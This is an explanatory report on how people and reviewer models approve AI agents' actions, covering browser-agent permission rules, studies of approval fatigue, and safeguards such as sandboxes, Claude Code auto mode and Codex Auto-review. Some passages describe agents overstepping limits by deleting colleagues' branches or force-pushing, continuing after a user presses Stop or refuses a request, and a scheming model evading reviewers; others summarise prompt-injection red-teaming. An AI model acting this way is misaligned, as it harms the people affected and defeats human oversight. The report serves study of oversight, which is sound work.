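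These rules have loosened in some places and tightened in others since 2025. In the first pilot, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, users had to confirm high-risk actions such as purchases and publishing content. The current guide bans purchases outright. It doesn't list publishing or sending messages among the actions that are banned or always need permission, so in automatic mode the agent can do both if the classifier allows it. Anthropic still advises users to stay close when the agent sends messages in their name. The larger change came in August 2026, when Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced that the agent no longer needed approval for every action. The ban on permanent deletion is stricter than any rule Anthropic sets for its coding agent, which can delete a branch if the automated check allows it.

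OpenAI loosened its rules on logins within weeks of launching ChatGPT's cloud browser. In July 2026, it limited the browser to public pages, with no credentials or payments (*Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*). In August, Notebookcheck reported that the browser could handle sites that require a login. The user types the password into a form that the model can't see, and then the agent continues. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* adds that the browser saves cookies, so a login can outlast the task. By default, the agent asks before using each website, but the user can change that setting. A person still has to log in, but doing so once may give the agent access to an account for many later tasks.

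On the desktop, Codex asks the user before it uses each application, with an "Always allow" option, and OpenAI says it may ask again before sensitive or disruptive actions. For other tools that Codex connects to, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* requires approval of any action that the tool's own labels mark as destructive. Whether Codex asks the user therefore depends partly on how carefully someone else labelled the tool.

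Google has relaxed the least. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* has the user review a plan and press a button before the agent starts. The agent then hands control to the user for payments, terms of service and new accounts, and asks for confirmation before sending messages, submitting forms or scheduling events. An April 2026 version from Google had nearly the same list but no confirmation at the start. The wording in both is cautious. Gemini "aims to" ask, and Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. The user is responsible for whatever Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

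Stopping the agent can also be harder than it looks. Gemini Spark, Google's assistant for longer tasks, can work through the user's own browser or through a remote one that keeps running after she closes her laptop. According to Google, if she presses "Stop" in the browser's side panel, Gemini tries to find a way to continue the task, possibly in the remote browser or with a different tool. To cancel the task, she has to press the "Stop" in Spark's own text box.

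## How often do people catch a harmful action when asked to approve it?

In recent experiments, people stopped between one in seven and three in four of the harmful actions they were asked to approve. The rate depended on how much trouble they expected and on the information in the prompt.

The lowest figure comes from Anthropic, which ran its experiment before it stopped asking Claude Code users for approval by default. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

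Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused to approve the command. The reviewer model behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The model blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the model had allowed, so both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. Adding a tester's judgement to the model's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

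Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. The model's refusal rate stayed flat. The testers' late-session rate was close to the roughly 3% of all permission prompts, most of them harmless, that Claude Code's real users reject. But each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of that prompt was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

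The experiment shows that people busy with another task will often approve a plainly dangerous command. It is much weaker evidence of how often developers would do so on their own projects. The testers had no colleagues' branches to lose, and any who guessed that the environment was disposable could reasonably approve almost anything. A developer who sees her company's production database named in a command has more to lose and knows better what belongs there. But people tend to be more careful when they know they are being evaluated, so the experiment could also overstate how often developers catch dangerous commands.

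The comparison with the model is also incomplete, because Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the people or the model in this experiment. A reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### When people expect trouble

People do much better when harmful requests are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned task and 7 were overeager. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action stopped 59.6% of the overeager ones and let through 94.1% of the necessary ones.

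Participants clearly read the prompts, because their answers varied with the action. About 21% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling, 35% allowed the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, and 88% allowed a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Some of these approvals are hard to call mistakes. The phone call went beyond the request, but a traveller might want it, and someone who reads the prompt and approves the call has consented to it.

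A second group in Yan's study saw only 10 prompts, because a model had already approved 8 harmless actions. This group stopped 53.9% of the overeager actions, so cutting the prompts almost in half did not make people more careful. The decisions took only about two minutes in total, though, which left little time for fatigue to set in.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game warns players about threats, and about 34% of the commands are threats. Over 409,000 decisions, the average player caught 66.3% of them. Many did so by refusing a great deal. Players blocked a routine command that clears old build files 45% of the time, and only about a fifth caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

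Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a rule the user had set. Those who saw a conventional approval prompt stopped 45% of the violations.

| Study | Reviewers | Harmful requests | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session, sometimes after 50 or more prompts | 13.6% |
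| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev | Players of a public game, warned about threats | About 34% | 66.3% |

These studies differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause, but ignorance is a poor explanation for the low figure at the top. Players of the game missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that erases everything on the machine, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that the company calls clearly dangerous. Unless the testers knew far less than the players, most of them probably didn't read the command. Everyday work is more like Anthropic's test than the game in that nearly every prompt a developer sees is harmless.

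### Do people review badly, or are they asked the wrong question?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click by reflex, but the approval rate alone can't establish that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

The same users reject 39% of plans, so they read and disagree when they get a question they can answer. A plan appears once, in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants, while a permission prompt can appear forty times in a morning and show a command whose effect may depend on files the user has never opened.

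The command that players in the game missed most often was "npm run analyze", which runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under that name. Here the script sent data to an outside server. The agent's history, displayed just above the prompt, included the text of the script, but 64.7% of players still approved the command. Players missed the three commands of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

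The same problem occurs outside games. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about how agents handled files and finds that the user's review contributed to what went wrong in 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command, such as "python3 setup.py", but not what it would do to the files.

Sometimes a full account of the command isn't enough for the user to catch a harmful action. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has already approved this recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is forbidden only because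 of how the agent made the file several steps earlier, which the approval prompt doesn't show.

To test what would help, they compared four prompts, each shown to 20 people.

| What the prompt showed | Violations approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact file, recipient and other details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
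| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the log and the stated consequence could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the violations, in a test where half of all requests were violations.

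The failures are therefore partly due to the prompt, and a better prompt gets better answers, but it takes twice as long to answer. At 200 prompts a day, well within the range Anthropic describes, a developer spending 33 seconds on each would need almost two hours, compared with less than one hour for conventional prompts. Few developers would accept that. A better prompt also doesn't help someone who has stopped reading, and Anthropic's testers missed harmful commands that needed no background to recognise.

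Refusing a request may also seem pointless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes one who refused several requests and then watched the agent continue another way. They couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. The study cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

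### Finished work that looks right

More time and a clearer view of the work help less than one might expect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python to complete six small programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check because of a defect in two others, and passed the check despite a silent defect in the remaining two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

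Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They handed over 34 of the 43 they missed (79%) with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more than the required check, but much of what they did could not have found the defect. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge would not. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

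Participants ran only general checks in 23 cases, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they didn't understand the evidence, and in 4 more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. People who found a defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8).

A visible failure seemed to sharpen participants' attention briefly. When a silent defect came right after a task whose check had failed, they fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

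These were defects in code, and nobody was asked to approve a dangerous action. The participants could also read the finished code with no one waiting for an answer, whereas an approver usually sees a single line of text while the agent waits for a reply.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about both in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67% did, a difference small enough to be chance. The share varied by type of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

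Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to review actions less closely before approving them. Only 20% of all respondents kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

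The 61% figure is self-reported and includes developers who approve only one of the seven types of action without close review, which is sensible when a command is familiar and harmless. The survey doesn't measure how many harmful actions anyone missed, but it does show that developers who read code carefully won't necessarily stop an agent from deleting a colleague's branch while working on a task. Developers who inspected line-by-line lists of changes were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky types of action without close review, perhaps because such a list gives them something concrete to check.

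### Supervising an agent on a website

Computer-use agents may encounter websites designed to mislead visitors. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 shopping, social media and video sites, each with one deceptive design, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the visitor's data. They first tested six agents alone. Then 22 people each did eight of the tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, an early OpenAI agent that had performed best of the six.

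Claude 3.7, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all from 2024 or 2025, each avoided 10 of the 16 deceptive designs, often by luck. Their written reasoning rarely mentioned the trick, and an agent that picked the first suitable item never ran into some of the tricks. When an agent noticed a trick, it sometimes went ahead anyway because avoiding it would have taken extra steps. Operator avoided 11 and stopped to ask the user about the other 5.

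| Deceptive design | People alone avoided it | Operator alone | People supervising Operator avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box ticked in advance | 33.3% | Stopped to ask | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | Stopped to ask | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | Stopped to ask | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | Stopped to ask | 25.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | Stopped to ask | 33.3% |
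| Average of the other 11 designs | 89.9% | Avoided all 11 | 98.4% |

People avoided an average of 72% of the 16 deceptive designs when working alone and 84.5% when supervising Operator. But much of the supervised result was due to Operator, which avoided 11 of the designs before its supervisor had to do anything. The five on which it stopped to ask are a better test of the human checkpoint. Supervisors avoided the deception in those five 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% when people worked alone, but nearly half of the decisions handed to a person still went wrong.

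The setup may also have made the supervisors look better at catching harmful actions than they were. They watched a recording and could skip the task if they disliked what they saw, and skipping counted as avoiding the trick whether or not they had spotted it. Letting the video play counted as approval, so supervisors could veto actions but never had to explicitly approve them.

Supervisors also noticed less deceptive design, reporting none 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling, meaning that people looked at whatever the agent had selected and ignored the rest of the page. One participant accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then went back to the site and decided they were probably too small.

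People also miss errors when they read a record of the agent's work afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a browser and lists its steps as it goes. In one task, people asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

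The researchers then built a display that lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and links each to the evidence. In the final study, participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would have scored 50%. Participants also spotted errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. The study had 12 participants, so the gain in accuracy could easily be chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence was the larger effect. In the earlier studies, people who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable.

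### Why attention fails

People can stop reading approval prompts because they are tired, or because they have learned, correctly, that the prompts are almost always harmless. Tiredness, or approval fatigue, is the usual explanation, and the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits it. The two causes need different remedies, because a break relieves fatigue but doesn't change what people expect. The drop from 50% to 9% after one correct task may not be real, but if it is, it looks more like renewed trust than exhaustion.

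Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A permission prompt encourages this because the agent has already chosen the action and the person only has to agree. Someone asked which branches to delete has to think about the branches, while someone asked to approve deleting twelve named branches can assume the agent has already done that thinking. Psychologists call the tendency to stay close to a first answer anchoring, and the rubbish bags may be an example.

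Both of these can happen within an hour. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* describes a slower process. When a machine takes over the routine part of a job, the operator loses the practice that kept her skilled and aware of what the system was doing. She still has to monitor the machine and handle its failures, which is the hardest part of the work. As the machine becomes more reliable, she gets less practice with failures, so she may be less prepared for the few that remain. A developer who tidies the repository herself every month knows which colleagues keep unfinished work in old branches, but after a year of leaving the job to an agent, she may no longer know.

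### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's irony to AI agents and summarise their thesis as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising an agent takes sustained attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task, and that long use of automated systems weakens all three. Current products make this worse because they show the agent's activity in a form suited to the agent, and in quantities nobody can follow, while the user is also trying to do her own work.

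Developers often train and evaluate models on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour agents that write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even rarer. An agent might also learn which failures its user is unlikely to notice.

The evidence on agents shows that people miss a large share of harmful actions and defects, and that they are often confident when they do. The evidence that they get worse during a session is much weaker. It comes from Anthropic's experiment, which gives some support, and from the game, which gives less, where players improved over the first few commands and then got worse towards the end.

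Evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker, so the feedback loop is plausible but has not yet been demonstrated. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other kinds of automation, a few studies of people who write with chatbots, and developers' own accounts of feeling distant from their code. None of the experiments above followed anyone for longer than a session or two. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but people who often used agents did no worse than people who seldom did. Their study compared 36 participants at a single point in time, so it can't rule out a slow decline, but it doesn't provide evidence of one.

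Another finding suggests qualifying the thesis, since the damage may come less from overseeing itself than from overseeing without ever learning the result. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. In the next round, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of them recognised the defect when they saw it, though they did not check more often. Some of the gain may come from practice with the tasks, but these people still got better at oversight by doing it and learning how they had done. An ordinary permission prompt gives no such feedback, so someone who approves a bad command may never find out it was bad.

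Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that would supply that feedback. A company could plant known errors in an agent's output and give a reviewer who misses one a break or more training. Anthropic's swapped prompt was a planted error too, but it was meant to measure the testers, not help them. Planted errors would also make bad requests more common, which might keep people reading. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results against staff.

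Other proposals slow the reviewer down or spare her attention. The product could ask her to record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or ask what assumption her approval rests on. It could group related actions for her to review together, and ask for her sign-off only on decisions that need human judgement. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues don't test these measures, and they concede that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. The measures can also take considerable time. Nobody can answer a searching question before each of several hundred commands, so the more demanding ones work only if the agent rarely asks for approval.

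Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The second is that better displays will solve the problem. They agree that displays are necessary but point out that even a good explanation needs an alert reader, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results support. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such models and that current rules require oversight now. This is an argument for some form of oversight, but it doesn't show that having a person answer prompts is the best form.

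Their proposal on roles would change the most about how people now use agents. They recommend that whoever approves an action should not benefit from its approval. With a coding agent, the approver is nearly always the developer who set the task, and every refusal delays her own work. A company could assign a colleague to approve the riskiest actions, as many already do for changes to code, but a developer working alone has no one else to ask.

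## What can take the place of a person approving each action?

Six mechanisms now perform some of the functions of a permission prompt, and products usually combine several of them. The table shows which of a checkpoint's four functions each one performs.

| Substitute | Stops bad actions | Gives consent | Keeps a person informed | Puts someone on record as having decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Yes, if the action would cross its boundary | No | Only when the agent asks to leave | No |
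| Fixed prohibition | Yes, if the action matches | Refuses it in advance | No | Yes, whoever wrote the rule |
| Reviewer model | Often | No, it infers consent from the user's words | Mostly about refusals | No |
| Approval of a plan | If the problem shows in the plan | Yes, to the plan | Yes, beforehand | Yes, for the plan |
| Monitoring with the power to interrupt | If someone reacts in time | No | Yes | Only that someone could have stopped it |
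| Reversibility | Undoes some of them | No | Only if someone reads the list of changes | No |

### Sandboxes and fixed prohibitions

With a sandbox, nobody has to approve each action the agent tries. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which the operating system lets Claude Code read and write in the current project folder but blocks changes to files outside it. Internet traffic has to pass through a proxy server. The same limits apply to any script or program the agent starts. If the agent tries to reach something outside the sandbox, the user decides whether to allow it.

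A sandbox offers protection whatever the agent's reasons are. Willison (2026) quotes an example from Anthropic in which neither an attacker nor an overeager agent can send out a password that never enters the sandbox. Anthropic acknowledges that a reviewer that relies on judgement will always miss something.

But a sandbox doesn't separate actions the user wanted from ones they didn't. An agent that can write anywhere in the project folder can delete every local branch there, including those with unfinished work. Blocking network access protects the remote branches but also prevents a lot of ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability and any task that needs network or host access breaks the isolation.

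Fixed prohibitions block certain actions whatever the user asked for. Claude Code has two kinds. A "deny rule" matches the text of a command and applies in every mode, even the one that skips permission checks. It is predictable, but the same action written differently may not match. A "hard deny" is a plain-English sentence that the reviewer model applies. It can cover an action however the agent writes it, but the model may misapply it. The built-in hard deny forbids sending code or secrets to outside destinations. According to Anthropic, a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

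Users can also state a prohibition in conversation, such as "don't push". Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that the reviewer rereads this message before each decision. In a long session, Claude Code condenses the conversation and may drop the message, which ends the prohibition. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

### How a reviewer model handles an action

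Most actions never reach a reviewer model. In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then allows nearly all read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo edits through version control, which stores earlier versions of a project. Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and attempts to launch more agents.

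Codex runs any action its sandbox permits without review. When the agent asks to use a blocked network connection, edit a file outside the sandbox or visit a new website, a second agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Requests to control a desktop application still go to the user. Under the default settings of either product, an attempt to delete branches on a shared server would go to the reviewer.

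The two companies give their reviewers different evidence. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's instruction file. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the results of the agent's commands, which may contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. Without them, though, the reviewer may lack evidence of where a name came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found that job in a list or invented it. Anthropic has since restored some facts. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and gives the reviewer the result.

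OpenAI's reviewer reads a shortened transcript that includes the agent's visible messages and command results, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. This gives it more evidence about who owns a branch, but also more text that might mislead it.

Auto mode decides in two stages. First, the model answers yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same material again and reasons before answering. More than twenty default rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. A listed exception or a user message specifically requesting the action overrides any block except a hard deny. OpenAI's reviewer likewise weighs the likely impact, the security policy and the user's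 intent, and approves some risky actions the user explicitly requested.

After a refusal, both products tell the agent to find a safer approach and not to seek the same result by other means. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable alternative more than half the time. A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse again.

Repeated refusals return control to the person. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to ordinary permission prompts, and it resumes once the user approves the action. Codex stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews. In an unattended run, where there may be nobody to prompt, Claude Code originally ended the run at the limit, but the current version refuses the action and lets the agent carry on.

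The person therefore hears about actions the reviewer blocks, but seldom about those it wrongly allows. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. In the branch example, asking "Did you mean the shared server too?" would have settled whether the user consented.

### What the makers' tests found

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before releasing it.

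| Test set | Number of actions | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 17% missed |
| Artificial attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

The reviewer let through about nine of the 52 overeager actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no overeager actions that nobody noticed.

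The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic accepted the additional misses to reduce interruptions.

OpenAI's figures show how little is left for a person to decide. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

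- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals, the agent continued by a safer path. After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The snapshot doesn't include how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. On artificial test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions prompted by injected instructions, but OpenAI doesn't give the sample size for either figure.

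Outside firms have also tested how well the reviewers resist attack. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode and recommended changes. After the reviewer was revised, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though some of those attacks had guided the changes. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the revised reviewer caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

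Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The Claude models resisted nearly all attacks even without a reviewer, when only 0.09% succeeded, so the comparison is poor evidence that Anthropic has the better reviewer. The effect of a reviewer is clearer for Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded without one. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards.

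### Did auto mode reduce harm in real use?

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers favoured auto mode by a wide margin, but the testers had nothing of their own at stake. For evidence from real work, the company examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

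Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained unrequested harm of severity 7 or more, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level tested.

This comparison shows that manual approval did not reliably prevent serious harm. It can't show that the same users would have suffered less harm in auto mode, because at that time users had to opt in to auto mode. Someone working on a live database may have kept manual approval because her work was dangerous, and she also had more opportunity to cause damage of severity 7. Many users also had standing rules, so some actions in "manually approved" sessions may have run without a prompt.

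The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions, but the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts look suspicious. The rates would then be 6.3% and 2.4% with no difference in the amount of harm. Anthropic doesn't publish how many sessions were flagged or how many there were in total in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. Assigning users to the two modes at random would give a much better comparison.

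### The hardest error is about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history stored on the server. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a later, similar one.

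Danger is easier to judge than consent because much of it is visible in the command. Deleting a remote branch is destructive whoever asks for it. Whether the user agreed to it depends on what she meant, which her words may not make clear. She may never have thought about the shared server when she asked for the clean-up. At a permission prompt, the user can decide for herself, but a reviewer model has to guess what she would have decided.

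Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The current rules require specific consent: under Anthropic's configuration guide, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" does not. An approval normally covers one action. As written, these rules again treat the user's silence as a refusal, but a model still has to apply them, and the original reviewer already had instructions to read consent conservatively.

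### Why an independent test found 81% missed

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests they had written, whose limits an agent could easily overstep. The requests were to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied in how specific they were, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the user had authorised the agent to act on.

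Claude attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those, or 81.0%. In the branch tasks, it allowed 17 of 22.

Part of the gap between this figure and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions the reviewer never examined. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder, so when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it sometimes edited the list directly. Version control offers less protection if changing a file can cancel a colleague's job.

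Among the 160 actions the reviewer did examine, it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones. Most of the gap therefore comes from the difficulty of the cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, with names that differed by a few characters, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work in which somebody had noticed the problem. Ji and colleagues stress that the two figures measure different workloads and don't contradict each other.

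Vague wording was probably not the main difficulty either. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit requests and 87.8% for the vaguest, with no steady rise in between. More likely, the reviewer lacked the necessary information. It was more likely to block a command that deleted many remote branches than one that deleted a single branch belonging to a colleague. To recognise the second as unauthorised, it would need information about whose branch it was, which often appears in the command results that Anthropic removes to protect the reviewer from hostile text.

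The 81% figure is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in everyday use. The test covered one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in artificial environments in April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. Another model graded the actions, though a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 44 of the grades. The test does show that a reviewer with a low error rate in ordinary use can do badly when it is hard to tell whether an action is permitted. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely when running unchecked and only 32.8% with auto mode.

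### What the makers do and don't claim

Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission prompts, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully check every action. When it made auto mode the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also states in its documentation that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

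Trębacz and colleagues concede similar limits. In its own tests, OpenAI found cases where people or other models could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect systems of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review also doesn't protect against a model that schemes, or strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

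These limits are awkward for a default setting, because a user who no longer gets prompts has to recognise a high-stakes change before the agent makes it. Claude Code's "ask rules" partly address this by forcing a permission prompt for chosen commands, even in auto mode. A team could require a prompt before every push to the shared server, which auto mode otherwise usually allows. Like deny rules, ask rules match the command as written, so they can miss another form of the same action. It's also unclear how carefully people would read these rarer prompts, since cutting the number of prompts almost in half did not help in Yan's experiment.

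### Approving a plan

Reviewer models are worst at judging whether the user has consented to an action, so one remedy is to get clearer consent before work begins. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and run exploratory commands, but it normally can't edit the project's files until the user approves its plan.

Approving the plan records the user's decision, but the usual "yes" in Claude Code also starts auto mode, and then no person checks whether each command stays within the plan. The other option, approving each edit manually, brings back the approval prompts.

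A plan helps more if it states the limits on what the agent may do. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested the same scenarios with and without an explicit statement of what the user had authorised. It found that Claude Code's rate of overeager behaviour was 17.1% without the statement and zero with it. The paper treats the zero as a problem for testing, because an agent that has the limits in writing doesn't need to infer them. For a user, that is a good reason to write them down. An instruction such as "Delete only my own merged local branches" takes a few seconds to type and removes much of the guesswork for both agent and reviewer.

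### Monitoring and interruption

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) lists real-time monitoring with the ability to intervene among the subjects that need more research. Its ten principles for managing the risks of agents include interruptibility and human oversight.

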